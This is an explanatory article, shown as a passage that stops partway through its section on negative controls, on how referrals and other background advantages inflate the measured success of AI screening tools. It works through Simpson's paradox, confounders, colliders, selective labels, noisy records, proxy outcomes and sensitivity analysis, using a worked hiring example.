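# Background advantages and Simpson's paradox in evaluations of AI screening tools

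## How a background advantage can pass for a tool's skill

A screening tool is an AI system that scores or sorts people, cases or images so that someone can decide which go forward. Employers use such tools to shortlist job applicants, hospitals to flag patients or scans, schools to spot pupils who may fall behind, and lenders to rank borrowers. Makers and buyers often judge these tools by outcomes, for example by whether the applicants a tool recommended passed more interviews than those it did not.

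People differ before any tool scores them. One applicant has a friend inside the firm, and one patient is sent for a scan because a doctor already suspects a tumour. A *background advantage* is a fact like these that affects the outcome whatever score the tool gives. (For a scan, the "advantage" is only a better chance that there is something to find.) If the tool also tends to favour people who have the advantage, their successes count towards the tool's record. A reader then needs a way to tell how much of that record comes from the tool's *own signal*, meaning what the score indicates about the outcome beyond the background facts.

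Job referrals are a realistic case. *Building AI Agents to Improve Job Referral Requests to Strangers* (2026) cites earlier research in which employee referrals raised applicants' chances of an interview and improved the quality of the people hired. Access to referrals is uneven, since many job seekers know nobody at the firm and ask strangers online. In the forum channel that the paper covers, 54% of such requests get no referral.

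### A firm with 1,000 applicants

A hypothetical firm has 1,000 applicants. Employees referred 400 of them, and a screening tool recommends 500. The firm interviews all 1,000 so that every applicant has an outcome, and a pass counts as a success. The interviewers do not know which applicants the tool recommended.

| | Recommended | Not recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Referred | 200 of 320 (62.5%) | 46 of 80 (57.5%) |
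| Not referred | 45 of 180 (25%) | 84 of 420 (20%) |
| All applicants | 245 of 500 (49%) | 130 of 500 (26%) |

A vendor would advertise the bottom row, where recommended applicants passed 49% of the time and the others 26%. This 23-point difference is the *raw gap*, the difference in outcomes with nothing held constant. The gap is much smaller in the two upper rows, where recommended applicants had a pass rate 5 points higher than the others, both among referred applicants and among unreferred ones. This is the *within-group gap*. Referred applicants had a pass rate 37.5 points higher than unreferred ones, whether or not the tool recommended them.

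These figures fit together exactly. Among the recommended, unreferred applicants pass at 25% and referred ones at 37.5 points more. Since 64% of the recommended (320 of 500) have a referral, their overall rate is 25 + 37.5 × 0.64, which is 49. Among the rest only 16% (80 of 500) have one, and their rate is 20 + 37.5 × 0.16, which is 26. Subtracting one line from the other gives

23 = 5 + 37.5 × (0.64 − 0.16) = 5 + 18.

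The bracket is the difference in the share referred. That difference accounts for 18 of the 23 points, and anything else the tool picked up accounts for the other 5. Demographers have long used similar calculations. Paglino (2026), in *The groupwise decomposition*, traces them to a method that Kitagawa published in 1955, which splits the difference between two populations' death rates into a part due to death rates at each age and a part due to the populations' age make-up. Here the gaps within the referred and unreferred groups are equal. If they differed, the 5 would become their average, weighted by the mix of referred and unreferred people among those the tool recommended, and the 37.5 would become the referral gap among those it did not recommend.

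The raw gap is a poor measure of the tool's skill, because the firm could expect a larger gap without the tool. Suppose the firm recommends all 400 referred applicants and picks another 100 at random from the unreferred ones. Referred applicants pass at 61.5% overall and unreferred ones at 21.5%, so the expected pass rate is 53.5% among the 500 picks and 21.5% among the rest. That is a raw gap of 32 points, nine more than the tool's, from a rule that uses no information about applicants except whether they were referred.

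A harmful tool can also look helpful. If the applicants it did not recommend pass at the same rates as before, but those it recommended do 5 points worse than the others in each group, the recommended pass rates are 52.5% among the referred (168 of 320) and 15% among the unreferred (27 of 180). A firm that followed this tool within either group would be choosing the weaker candidates. Overall, though, 195 of the 500 recommended applicants pass, or 39%, compared with the same 26% as before among those not recommended. The raw gap is still +13 points because the within-group gap of −5 is added to a background advantage of 18. A raw gap that points the opposite way from the gap inside every group is called a *Simpson's reversal*. With these referral figures, any tool whose within-group gap lies between zero and −18 points would look helpful.

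The same calculation can make a good tool look harmful. Suppose the tool again has a 5-point advantage in each group but mostly recommends unreferred people, so that 16% of its picks have a referral, compared with 64% of the rest. The raw gap is then 5 − 18, or −13 points. Teng and Lin (2026), in *De-paradox Tree*, describe a case of this kind in data on a government-funded job-training programme in the United States. Participants earned less than non-participants overall, but more among Black people and more among everyone else. Black people had lower incomes to begin with and joined the programme more often. Charpentier (2025), in *When Numbers Mislead Us*, gives an invented example of two hospitals. Hospital A loses 50% of its patients and Hospital B 40%, although A loses a smaller share of the seriously ill (60% against 70%) and of the healthier (20% against 30%). A's overall death rate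 is higher because it takes three times as many seriously ill patients. Charpentier adds that a hospital can climb a ranking by admitting easier cases. A toolmaker could do much the same by giving referrals more weight.

### Simpson's paradox

Statisticians noticed the problem early. According to Pearl (2013), in *Understanding Simpson's Paradox*, Karl Pearson and two colleagues in 1899 and George Udny Yule in 1903 reported associations that appear in mixed data but not within the separate groups, or within the groups but not in the mixed data. The logicians Cohen and Nagel published a full reversal in 1934. The subject is named after Edward Simpson, who wrote about it in 1951, and Blyth called it a paradox in 1972.

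Yule (1927), in *An Introduction to the theory of statistics*, gives an example that could serve as a warning to anyone evaluating a screening tool. A hospital has 100 men and 100 women with a disease that kills 30% of the men and 60% of the women. Doctors give a new but useless treatment to 80% of the men and 40% of the women. Deaths number 48 out of 120 (40%) among treated patients and 42 out of 80 (52.5%) among untreated patients. If those two percentages were published without mentioning sex, the treatment would seem to save lives. Yule recommended stating the results separately for each sex or treating the same proportion of both. He also warned that doctors might choose the milder cases for treatment, perhaps without knowing it, which would create the same false impression without leaving any sign of it in the records.

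The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) reprints Simpson's own figures, in which half of the treated patients and half of the untreated recover, even though treatment goes with better recovery among both men (61% against 57%) and women (44% against 40%). The encyclopedia describes several varieties of the paradox, which the invented firm can illustrate. A tool with a gap of −5 points within each group produces a full reversal. A tool with no signal of its own would show a raw gap of 18 points, which is the variety named after Yule, where there is an association in the total but none inside the groups. The original tool, with a gap of 5 points in each group and 23 overall, shows the broadest variety, the amalgamation paradox, in which the overall association lies outside the range of the group figures. Because nothing reverses in this last case, people are unlikely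 to look for the paradox.

A reversal is possible only if two conditions hold. First, the background fact must be associated with both the recommendation and the outcome. If equal shares of the recommended and the rest had referrals, the bracket in the identity would be zero. Second, the group rates must overlap. If the worst-placed recommended group did better than the best-placed group among the rest, no mixture of the groups could reverse the order. In the example the rates overlap widely, since unreferred people with a recommendation pass at 25% and referred people without one at 57.5%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites simulations by Pavlides and Perlman in which full reversals occurred in at most about 3% of randomly generated tables, but doubts how far that figure applies to real data. For screening tools, it probably understates the risk. Developers often train a tool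 on past successes, and the tool will then tend to pick up whatever accompanied success, including referrals or their traces, so an association between score and advantage is a normal result of training.

Researchers disagree about why people find reversals so hard to believe. Pearl argues that people read the percentages as effects of an action. He proves that their disbelief is sound for actions, because an action that raises the chance of success in each group must also raise it in the whole population, provided it does not change the relative sizes of the groups. This rule does not apply to a comparison between people who happen to have a recommendation and people who happen not to have one. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues object, as the encyclopedia reports, that marbles poured from two bags into a box produce the same surprise even though no causes are involved. When they showed university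 students the inequalities alone, only 12% saw that the group figures do not determine how the overall figures compare.

### Pooled figures or split figures

Split figures are sometimes the wrong ones to use. *The Role of Exchangeability in Inference* (Lindley and Novick, 1979) shows this by applying the same numbers to two cases. In the first, 50% of 40 treated patients recover, compared with 40% of 40 untreated patients, but the treated do 10 percentage points worse among both men and women. A doctor should go by the split figures and withhold the treatment. In the second case, the treated and untreated patients are replaced by white and black varieties of a plant, recovery by high yield, and sex by whether the plant grew tall. The white variety now yields more overall but less among both tall and short plants, and a farmer should plant it. Pearl points out that the variety affects height,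 so growing tall may be how the white plants come to yield more.

The hiring table permits the same trick. Keep every number and change one label, so that the rows separate applicants who had a preparation call with a recruiter from those who had none, and suppose that recruiters mostly ring people whom the tool recommends. If nothing else distinguishes the two halves, a recommendation now raises an applicant's chance of passing by the full 23 points, 18 of them by way of the call. Splitting the table by calls would throw those 18 points away. (They are still no evidence of an eye for talent. Recruiters who rang people drawn by lot would have helped them just as much.)

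The table alone cannot settle which of the two stories is right, because either could have produced it. Choosing between them requires knowing what causes what. Arah (2008), in *The role of causal reasoning in understanding Simpson's paradox*, accordingly treats the whole puzzle as one of choosing which variables to adjust for. Scientific American's *How a statistical paradox can make research findings fall apart* says there is "no universal answer", which is true of the numbers alone, but Pearl has a rule for anyone who can draw the causes as arrows. Under his back-door criterion, one can find the effect of a recommendation on passing by splitting the data by a third variable, provided that the recommendation does not influence that variable and that the variable blocks every roundabout path that starts with an arrow into the recommendation. Referral meets this criterion if it is the only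 thing that influences both the recommendation and passing. Averaging each column over the referral mix of all 1,000 applicants then gives pass rates of 40% with a recommendation and 35% without, which restores the 5-point difference.

Four terms from this way of thinking recur in the evidence on screening tools.

A *confounder* affects both the outcome and either the score or the use of the tool, so it creates a gap that the tool did not cause. Referral is a confounder if the employee who refers a friend also polishes the friend's CV, which raises the score, and tells the friend what interviewers like to hear, which helps in the interview.

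Often the firm has no record of referrals and must use a *proxy*, a measured variable that stands in for the missing one, such as whether an applicant once shared an employer with a current member of staff. If the proxy matched referral for every applicant, splitting by it would reproduce the table exactly. *Finding Non-Redundant Simpson's Paradox from Multidimensional Data* (Yang, Pei and colleagues, 2025) treats this case formally. If the match is looser, some of the 18 points usually remain after the split and look like the tool's skill.

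A *mediator* is a variable through which the tool affects the outcome, such as the preparation call. Holding it constant removes part of the effect being measured. School data reproduced in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy could lead to a related mistake. Between 1992 and 2002, the average verbal score on the SAT, the American college admission test, rose from 501 to 516, but it fell among pupils at every school grade from A+ to C. Schools had started grading more generously, so the best pupils at each grade moved up to the grade above. Someone who held grades constant would have wrongly concluded that pupils were getting worse.

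Finally, a *collider* is a variable that two others both affect, and selecting on it creates a false link between them. Pearl illustrates this with two fair coins. They are unrelated, but once we know that at least one came up tails, heads on one means tails on the other. In hiring, the invitation to interview is a collider. Suppose that the firm invites only people who are referred or recommended, 580 in all, and keeps no results for the other 420. Everyone invited without a recommendation then has a referral. They pass at 57.5% and the recommended at 49%, so the original tool seems to favor weaker candidates by 8.5 points, despite its 5 points of real signal in each group. Even Teng and Lin's algorithm, which searches data for the groups behind a misleading association, relies on the user to have kept colliders out.

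### Three different questions

Much of the confusion about screening tools comes from reports that fail to separate three questions: whether the score predicts the outcome, whether it adds anything to what the firm already knew, and whether using it changes outcomes. For the 1,000 applicants, each question has a different answer.

Prediction is the easiest to establish, and the raw gap is evidence for it. A common measure is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores above a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The recommendation alone has an AUC of 0.62, so it does predict who will pass, whatever the reason. A firm with no information about referrals could benefit somewhat from using it.

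This firm has that information. Referral alone has an AUC of 0.70, and referral and recommendation together reach 0.72. The tool's *added value*, the improvement in prediction when its score is added to a model that already includes the background facts, is about 0.01. Calculating it doesn't require a theory of causes, only a list of what the firm knew before the tool ran, which excludes a preparation call made afterwards.

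Neither figure gives the *effect of use*, the change in outcomes when people make decisions with the tool instead of without it. Suppose that the firm can afford 500 interviews. If it used to draw names by lot, it could expect 187.5 passes, and inviting the tool's 500 picks raises that to 245. If it used to invite all the referred applicants and fill the last 100 places by lot, it could expect 267.5, and handing the choice to the tool costs it more than 22 good candidates. It would do best to keep inviting the referred and let the tool fill only those last 100 places, for about 271. One tool, with one AUC, has an effect of plus 57.5, minus 22.5 or plus 3.5, depending on what it replaces and how far the firm follows it. (Whether a firm ought to lean on referrals at all, given who can get them, is another matter.)

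Even this assumes that an interview only reveals whether somebody is good enough. In medicine or schooling, the decision is meant to change the outcome. *Bridging Predictions and Interventions* (2026) explains that an evaluator then sees what happened to a person under the decision that was made and must estimate what would have happened under the other. Predictive accuracy is a poor substitute for that estimate. *Just Trial Once* (2025) simulates two models that alert staff to patients at risk, and the model that predicts the disease more accurately improves survival less. A simulation shows only that this can happen, but *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) argues that institutions that pursue accuracy and neglect the setting can harm the people they mean to help.

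This is partly because a tool seldom makes the decision itself. A recruiter or a judge sees the score and may follow it, ignore it or follow it only for some people, so *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) recommends that evaluators ask how much introducing the system changes the outcome that matters. Some studies measure more than one of the three quantities. *Better Together* (2025), which studies AI interviews in hiring, reports both an added value (AUC rose by 0.18 for junior candidates and 0.08 for others) and an effect of use (final-interview pass rates were about 20 percentage points higher than under résumé screening).

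## When adjustment fails: what theory shows

Evaluators who know about a background advantage usually adjust for it. In the hiring example, splitting the 1,000 applicants by referral reduces the 23-point raw gap to exactly the 5 points that come from the tool's own signal. Adjustment seldom works this well for real firms. Their referral records may contain errors, they may know outcomes only for the people they hired, or they may hold constant something the tool itself caused. In each case the adjusted figure is wrong but looks as credible as the correct one would.

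### The omitted-variable formula

Most evaluators adjust with a regression, an equation that predicts the outcome from several variables at once. For the 1,000 applicants the full equation is

pass rate (%) = 20 + 5 × recommended + 37.5 × referred,

where each variable is 1 for yes and 0 for no. An evaluator without referral data has to drop the last term and gets 26 + 23 × recommended. A standard result gives the size of the error:

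coefficient without the omitted variable = coefficient with it + impact × imbalance.

Cinelli and Hazlett (2020), in *Making sense of sensitivity*, call the last two quantities the impact and the imbalance. The impact is the difference in outcome between people who differ by one unit on the omitted variable but match on everything in the equation, here 37.5 points. The imbalance is the difference in the omitted variable between recommended people and others who match on everything else, here 0.64 − 0.16, or 0.48. Their product is 18 points, the amount by which the raw gap overstates the tool's effect.

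The formula is arithmetic, so it holds whether or not any coefficient measures an effect. It applies whether the tool reads referrals off the application form or merely gives high scores to the kind of CV that referred people send. It also doesn't depend on sample size, so a firm with a million applicants would measure the 23 points very precisely and be just as wrong about the tool.

### A referral record with mistakes in it

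Suppose the firm does keep a record of referrals, and it is right for 80% of referred applicants and 80% of unreferred ones. Of the 320 people with both a referral and a recommendation, the record correctly lists 256 as referred. It also wrongly lists 36 of the 180 who had a recommendation but no referral. The pass rate is 62.5% in the first group and 25% in the second, so 169 of these 292 people pass. The same steps give the other cells, which include fractions because they are expected numbers.

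| | Recommended | Not recommended | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded as referred | 169 of 292 (57.9%) | 53.6 of 148 (36.2%) | 21.7 points |
| Recorded as unreferred | 76 of 208 (36.5%) | 76.4 of 352 (21.7%) | 14.8 points |

In the record, 44% of applicants are in the upper row and 56% are in the lower. Weighting the two gaps by these shares gives an adjusted gap of about 17.8 points. The adjustment has removed barely 5 of the 18 points it should have removed.

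This happens because true referral is still unbalanced within each row. Among people recorded as referred, 88% of those recommended had really been referred, compared with 43% of the others. Among people recorded as not referred, the shares are 31% and 5%. The average imbalance is about 0.34, down from 0.48, and 37.5 × 0.34 gives the 12.8 points that remain on top of the tool's 5. A record with 95% accuracy does better, with gaps of 12.0 and 7.8 points and an average of 9.6, but nearly half of that adjusted figure still comes from referral.

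A firm that knows its error rate can correct for the errors. The records show 58.4% of recommended applicants as referred. With a 20% error rate, if the true share is p, then 0.8p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.584, so p is 0.64. Applying the same correction separately to those who passed and those who failed recovers the original table. To learn the error rate, the firm has to check some records against the truth. The correction also assumes that errors are equally common among recommended and other applicants, and among those who pass and those who fail.

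Few evaluators run such a check, and this leads to false findings of added value. *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) illustrates the problem with ice cream. On hot days, people buy more of it and more people drown in swimming pools. In simulated data for 120 days, ice-cream sales and pool deaths had a correlation of 0.49, which fell to −0.02 after adjusting for the recorded temperature. Adjusting for people's own ratings of the heat instead left a correlation of 0.33. Over 10,000 repetitions, ice-cream sales seemed to help predict pool deaths beyond the effect of heat 92% of the time.

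The heat ratings had a reliability of 0.40, meaning that 40% of their variation reflected the actual temperature. The 80%-accurate referral record has a reliability of about 0.35, and the 95%-accurate one about 0.80, a level that psychologists conventionally accept. Westfall and Yarkoni calculate how often a standard test, designed to give a false positive 5% of the time, would wrongly indicate that a useless measure makes its own contribution. The rate typically peaks at reliabilities between 0.3 and 0.7. It also rises with the size of the study, because a large sample makes the leftover confounding easier to detect. With 3,000 people, correlations of 0.3 and a reliability of 0.4, the false positive rate is 48%. With 30,000 people and weaker correlations of 0.2, it is 76% at the same reliability and still 25% at a reliability of 0.8.

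The hiring firm would fare worse. Under the 80% record, a tool with no signal of its own would show an adjusted gap of 12.8 points. That is about four times the standard error with 1,000 applicants, so nearly every such study would report a statistically significant benefit. The report would be true in a narrow sense, since the score does improve on the firm's records. But the firm could get the same improvement more cheaply by asking applicants whether anyone referred them.

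Westfall and Yarkoni recommend structural equation models, which account for the unreliability of each measure. These models bring the false alarm rate back to 5% if their assumptions hold, but they often need surprisingly large samples.

### Outcomes only for the people selected

Suppose the same numbers describe success in the job instead of passing an interview, and the firm hires everyone who has a referral or a recommendation from the tool, then tracks only its hires. The tool appears to do harm, as it did with the interview invitations earlier, because 49% of recommended hires succeed, against 57.5% of other hires. Recommended applicants are more likely than other applicants to have a referral, but recommended hires are less likely than other hires to have one (64% against 100%).

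Epidemiologists know this as Berkson's bias, after a 1946 description of how hospital admission distorts the links between diseases. *Healthcare utilization is a collider* gives a simple example in which gout and rheumatoid arthritis are unrelated. Students who check the charts of 10,000 patients find no link, while students who look only at the rheumatology clinic conclude that gout might protect against arthritis. This happens because a clinic patient without gout must have come for some other reason, and arthritis is a likely one.

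When past decisions determine which outcomes can be observed, evaluations of screening tools face what is usually called the selective-labels problem. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) illustrates it with bail, where a court learns whether a defendant fails to return only if the judge released that defendant. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) describes the same problem in child welfare, where some outcomes, such as placement in foster care, can appear only in cases that staff chose to investigate. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) attributes the problem to data that come from the same decision system people hope to improve.

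Splitting the hires by referral corrects part of the error. Among referred hires, 62.5% of the recommended do well, compared with 57.5% of the others, which is the right answer. No such comparison is possible among unreferred hires, because the firm hired none of the 420 applicants who had neither advantage. The usual correction for selection gives extra weight to the hires who most resemble the people turned away, but here no hire resembles them. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, warn that such corrections often fail even when the records include everything relevant.

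Usually the records do omit something. Suppose a recruiter telephones the 420 unreferred applicants the tool did not recommend and hires the 60 who impress her most, and 30 of them do well. Their success rate is 50%, compared with 25% for unreferred hires the tool recommended. Even after a flawless adjustment for referral, a recommendation seems to lower the success rate by 25 points, although only 20% of the 420 would have done well if all had been hired. The comparison is misleading because the recruiter's unrecorded impressions determined whose outcomes the firm would see. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) points out that most existing methods assume no such unrecorded factor affects selection.

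It proposes bounds instead. The firm doesn't know how the 360 people whom the recruiter passed over would have done. If none of them would have succeeded, the success rate among the 420 is 30 out of 420, or 7%, and the tool has an 18-point advantage among unreferred people. If all of them would have succeeded, the rate is 93% and the tool has a 68-point disadvantage. That range is too wide to be useful, but an assumption can narrow it. Suppose the firm trusts its recruiter enough to assume that the people she rejected would have succeeded at most half as often as those she chose. The tool's advantage then lies between −4 and +18 points. This range still includes zero, so even with the assumption, the data don't show whether the tool has an advantage.

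Getting a single number requires further assumptions. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) assumes that selection is unrelated to the outcome among people with the same recorded facts, and that everyone had some chance of being selected. The recruiter's telephone calls violate the first condition, and the original hiring rule violates the second. Breaking results down by group does not avoid this problem. In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) show that comparisons between subgroups may be invalid under selection unless the evaluator states how the selection came about.

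### Holding constant what the tool brought about

Suppose next that the firm hires all 1,000 applicants and that referrals are equally common among the recommended and the rest. Managers send 80% of the recommended hires and 30% of the others on an extra training course. The course raises anyone's chance of success by 20 points, and recommended hires do 5 points better than others with the same training. Overall, recommended hires do 15 points better (5 + 20 × (0.8 − 0.3)), but an evaluator who adjusts for training finds a difference of 5 points.

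Both figures are correct, but they measure different things. The 5 points measure the tool's own signal. The 15 points are what a new hire gains from being recommended, if the recommendation also causes the 5 points. Neither figure measures the effect of using the tool. The managers gave out 550 training places. If they would have given out 550 without the tool, the course does the firm as much good either way, and 10 of the 15 points are a benefit shifted from some employees to others.

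Adjusting for training can also create a gap where none exists. Suppose half of all hires are keen, regardless of what the tool recommended, and that keen hires succeed 60% of the time and the rest 40%. Neither training nor the recommendation affects success. Managers train everyone who is recommended or keen. Among trained hires, half of those with a recommendation are keen, so 50% succeed. Those without a recommendation are all keen, so 60% succeed. The raw gap is zero, but adjusting for training makes the useless tool look harmful by 10 points. This happens because training is a collider, meaning that both the recommendation and keenness affect it.

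Effective help can hide the accuracy of the tool that directed it. *Ground(less) Truth* describes a policy of selective intervention, in which an organisation gives resources to the people at highest risk. Suppose a school tutors all 100 pupils flagged by a tool, 60 of whom would fail without help, and tutoring prevents half of those failures. Among 100 pupils the tool did not flag, 30 fail. Both groups then have a recorded failure rate of 30%, and the tool's measured AUC is 0.5, the same as random guessing. Splitting the data by tutoring cannot reveal the tool's accuracy, because only the flagged pupils were tutored, and all of them were.

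### Why the two coefficients are not alike

The full hiring equation has 37.5 beside referral and 5 beside the recommendation. It is tempting to conclude that a referral matters seven and a half times as much as the tool. Westreich and Greenland (2013), in *The Table 2 Fallacy*, explain why one regression does not support such comparisons. (The name refers to the table in which medical papers usually list their adjusted results.)

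Their example is a study of whether HIV infection raises the risk of stroke, with adjustment for smoking and age. If smoking makes infection more likely, the coefficient for HIV gives its whole effect, but the coefficient for smoking leaves out the effect smoking has through HIV. In the hiring example, referral comes before the tool runs and may affect its score, perhaps because a friend at the firm improves the CV. The tool recommends 80% of referred applicants and 30% of the others, and within each group, recommended applicants pass 5 points more often than the rest. If nothing else distinguishes the two groups, a referral raises the pass rate by 37.5 points directly and by 5 × 0.5, or 2.5 points, through the recommendation, for a total effect of 40 points. The coefficient for referral leaves out only 2.5 points because the tool's signal is so weak. With a 30-point within-group gap, it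 would leave out 15.

Each coefficient may also need its own controls. Suppose people with long experience in the trade get more referrals, because they know more employees, and also do better in interviews. If experience influences the recommendation only through referral, adjusting for referral is enough to get the tool's coefficient right. The coefficient for referral is still wrong, because it mixes the benefit of knowing someone with the benefit of experience. Westreich and Greenland suggest fitting a separate model for each variable whose effect one wants to know.

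*Conducting descriptive epidemiology and causal inference studies using observational data*, a guide for stroke researchers, goes further and says that the coefficients of adjustment variables are not worth reporting. That advice seems too strict for screening tools. The referral coefficient is the impact in the omitted-variable formula, and readers need it to judge how much a faulty referral record could distort the results. They can also use it to compare how well referral and the tool predict. But they cannot treat the coefficients for referral and the tool as the effects of giving somebody a referral and giving somebody a recommendation.

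### Groups with nobody to compare

Adjustment compares people who have the same background but different scores, so it requires that such people exist. Teng and Lin list this condition, which statisticians call overlap or positivity, among the assumptions of causal inference. It means that everyone must have had some chance of being in the other comparison group.

Adjustment fails when a tool relies heavily on the background advantage. If the tool recommends 396 of the 400 referred applicants and 6 of the 600 others, the comparison among referred applicants rests on only four people without a recommendation, and one more pass among them would shift the gap by 25 percentage points. If the tool recommended all 400 and nobody else, recommendation and referral would be identical in the data, and no method could separate their effects.

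Software will often report an answer even when adjustment fails. Suppose a lender experimentally gives loans to everybody, and a tool gives a favourable score to every applicant with an income above £40,000 and an unfavourable score to everyone else. Suppose also that 90% of those above that line repay and 70% of those below it, perhaps because better-paid people have steadier jobs, and that repayment does not vary with income within either group. A regression that adjusts for income with a straight line will then attribute the whole 20-point difference to the tool, although income alone accounts for it. The usual remedy is to compare only people who could have received either score. This gives no estimate for anybody else, and in this example it would exclude everyone because income determines the score.

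### When the outcome is itself a stand-in

So far we have assumed that the measured outcome is what the firm cares about. Often it is a proxy too, and then even a perfect adjustment for background can give the wrong answer. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied a commercial tool that health systems use to find patients with complex needs for programmes that offer extra nursing and appointments. By industry estimates, tools of this type are applied to about 200 million people in the United States each year. The tool predicts what a patient will cost, on the reasoning that sicker patients cost more.

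The researchers had the scores, bills and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary-care patients at a large academic hospital. Black patients had on average 58% more active chronic illnesses (1.90 against 1.20), but their care cost only 12% more ($8,442 against $7,540 a year). Because access to care is unequal, less money is spent on Black patients than on equally ill White patients. At the 97th percentile of the score, the threshold at which the hospital automatically put patients forward for the programme, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients 3.8. Obermeyer and colleagues then simulated a tool without this difference by replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the two groups were equally ill at the threshold. This raised the Black share of selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

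A buyer who checked the tool against later costs could have been satisfied, because cost looked like an effective proxy by some measures of accuracy. Adding more background variables would not have exposed the fault, which was the choice of cost as the outcome. Exposing it required checking the tool against a second outcome, illness itself. Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias* reports that the manufacturer confirmed the finding on national data for more than 3.5 million patients. A new version that combined predictions of cost and of health reduced the bias by 86% on one measure.

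The same fault can make a test of added value misleading. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) proves that adding a variable can improve predictions of a proxy while worsening predictions of the true outcome. In models where the added variable has a linear effect, this is guaranteed if the variable is related to the proxy and the true outcome in opposite directions when the other variables are held constant. The paper's example is a model that predicts arrests as a proxy for crime. Of two people with the same arrest record, the one from a heavily policed neighbourhood has probably committed fewer offences, because it takes fewer to build up that record there, but is more likely to be arrested again. Adding neighbourhood therefore makes the model better at predicting arrests but can make it worse at predicting crime.

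A hiring tool carries a similar risk if success is measured by managers' ratings and managers go easy on people their friends refer. A score that picks up signs of a referral will predict the ratings well, but we can't tell from the ratings whether it also predicts good work.

### How strong a hidden advantage would have to be

Since no one can adjust for what no one recorded, some statisticians turn the problem round and ask how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to overturn the result. This is sensitivity analysis. Cinelli and Hazlett rewrite the omitted-variable formula so that it needs only ordinary regression output and two guesses. One guess, A, is the share of the remaining variation in the outcome that the hidden variable would explain. The other, B, is the share of the variation in the recommendation that it would explain. Then

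bias ÷ estimate = √(A × B ÷ (1 − B)) ÷ f,

where f is the estimate's t-value (the estimate divided by its standard error) over the square root of the degrees of freedom, which is roughly the number of people.

If a firm has no referral data and its regression gives a gap of 23 points, with a t-value of 7.73 and 998 degrees of freedom, then f = 7.73/√998 = 0.245. Cinelli and Hazlett's *robustness value* is how strongly a hidden variable would have to be related to both the recommendation and the outcome to reduce the estimate to zero, assuming the two relationships are equally strong. The formula is ½(√(f⁴ + 4f²) − f²), which gives 21.6%. A hidden variable that explained less than 21.6% of the remaining variation in both the recommendation and the outcome could not account for the whole gap.

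The robustness value alone can't establish whether referral explains away the result, though a vendor might well quote it as reassurance. In the table, referral explains 24% of the variation in recommendations and 11.6% of the remaining variation in passing. One figure is above the robustness value and the other below, so we need the full formula. The square root of 0.116 × 0.24 ÷ 0.76 is 0.191, and dividing by 0.245 gives 0.78. Referral therefore accounts for 78% of the 23 points, or 18, as before. This shows that a variable that explains less than an eighth of the remaining variation in the outcome can account for most of a highly significant result.

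After adjusting for referral, the remaining 5 points have a robustness value of only 4.8%. Their t-value is 1.6, so with 1,000 applicants the firm could not rule out chance, let alone a second hidden advantage. More applicants would help rule out chance but not the hidden advantage.

The difficulty is deciding how strong a hidden variable could plausibly be. *sensemakr*, the guide to a software package for these calculations, uses a survey of 1,276 refugees from Darfur in which people injured in attacks on their villages held more peaceful attitudes. Attackers singled out women but otherwise struck villagers more or less indiscriminately, so the researchers use gender as the benchmark. A hidden variable as strong as gender would explain 12.5% of the remaining variation in attitudes and 0.9% of the variation in injury. Both figures are below the robustness value of 13.9%, so such a variable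 could not explain the result away. This argument depends on the attacks being largely indiscriminate. Screening tools do not select people haphazardly, and an unrecorded advantage may easily be stronger than any recorded one. The guide also notes that such an analysis cannot show whether the hidden variable exists.

The E-value, which *Challenges in Statistics* (2025) credits to Ding and VanderWeele, does a similar job for ratios. Recommended applicants pass 49 ÷ 26, or 1.88, times as often as the others. For a ratio R above 1, the E-value is R + √(R × (R − 1)), here about 3.2. A confounder related equally strongly to the recommendation and to passing could explain away the ratio only if it were at least 3.2 times as common among the recommended and multiplied the chance of passing by at least 3.2. Referral is 4 times as common among the recommended and multiplies the pass rate by up to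 2.875. A confounder with those two strengths could produce a ratio as high as 4 × 2.875 ÷ (4 + 2.875 − 1), or 1.96, which is above the observed 1.88. The method is therefore correct that referral might explain the whole gap, though it actually explains most of it but not all.

Economists more often report Emily Oster's δ, which compares how strongly the hidden variables are related to the treatment (here, the recommendation) to how strongly the recorded ones are. Many researchers regard a finding as robust if δ would have to exceed 1 before the effect fell to zero. Masten and Poirier (2022), in *The Effect of Omitted Variables on the Sign of Regression Coefficients*, prove that this rule is misleading, because the estimate can change sign without passing through zero. Unless one also limits how large the bias may be, a δ of 1 or less is always enough to permit a reversal. In a study of social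 clubs and the rise of the Nazi party, for example, the data fit an effect with the opposite sign at a δ of only 0.586, even though δ would have to reach −32, a value that looks extremely safe, to make the effect exactly zero.

Oster's main result also assumes that the recorded variables are unrelated to the hidden one. *Assessing Omitted Variable Bias* (2022) reports that earlier methods can give wrong answers about robustness when they are related. A firm violates this assumption if it lacks referral data but records who once worked with a current employee. *How Robust are Robustness Checks?* (2026) notes that the bias from recorded variables need not be informative about the bias from unrecorded ones. *An Axiomatic Approach to Comparing Sensitivity Parameters* (2025) adds that there are many ways to define the relative importance of recorded and unrecorded variables, each leading to a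 different check. Because an evaluator can choose the check that gives the most favorable result, evaluators should name their measure before seeing the results.

### Negative controls and pairs of proxies

Some hidden advantages leave traces that an evaluator can use. A *negative control* is an outcome that the hidden advantage affects but the tool, and whatever the tool is supposed to detect, does not. If the recommended still do better on it after adjustment, the adjustment is incomplete. (The German breast-screening study PRAIM included a placebo test, a close relative.)

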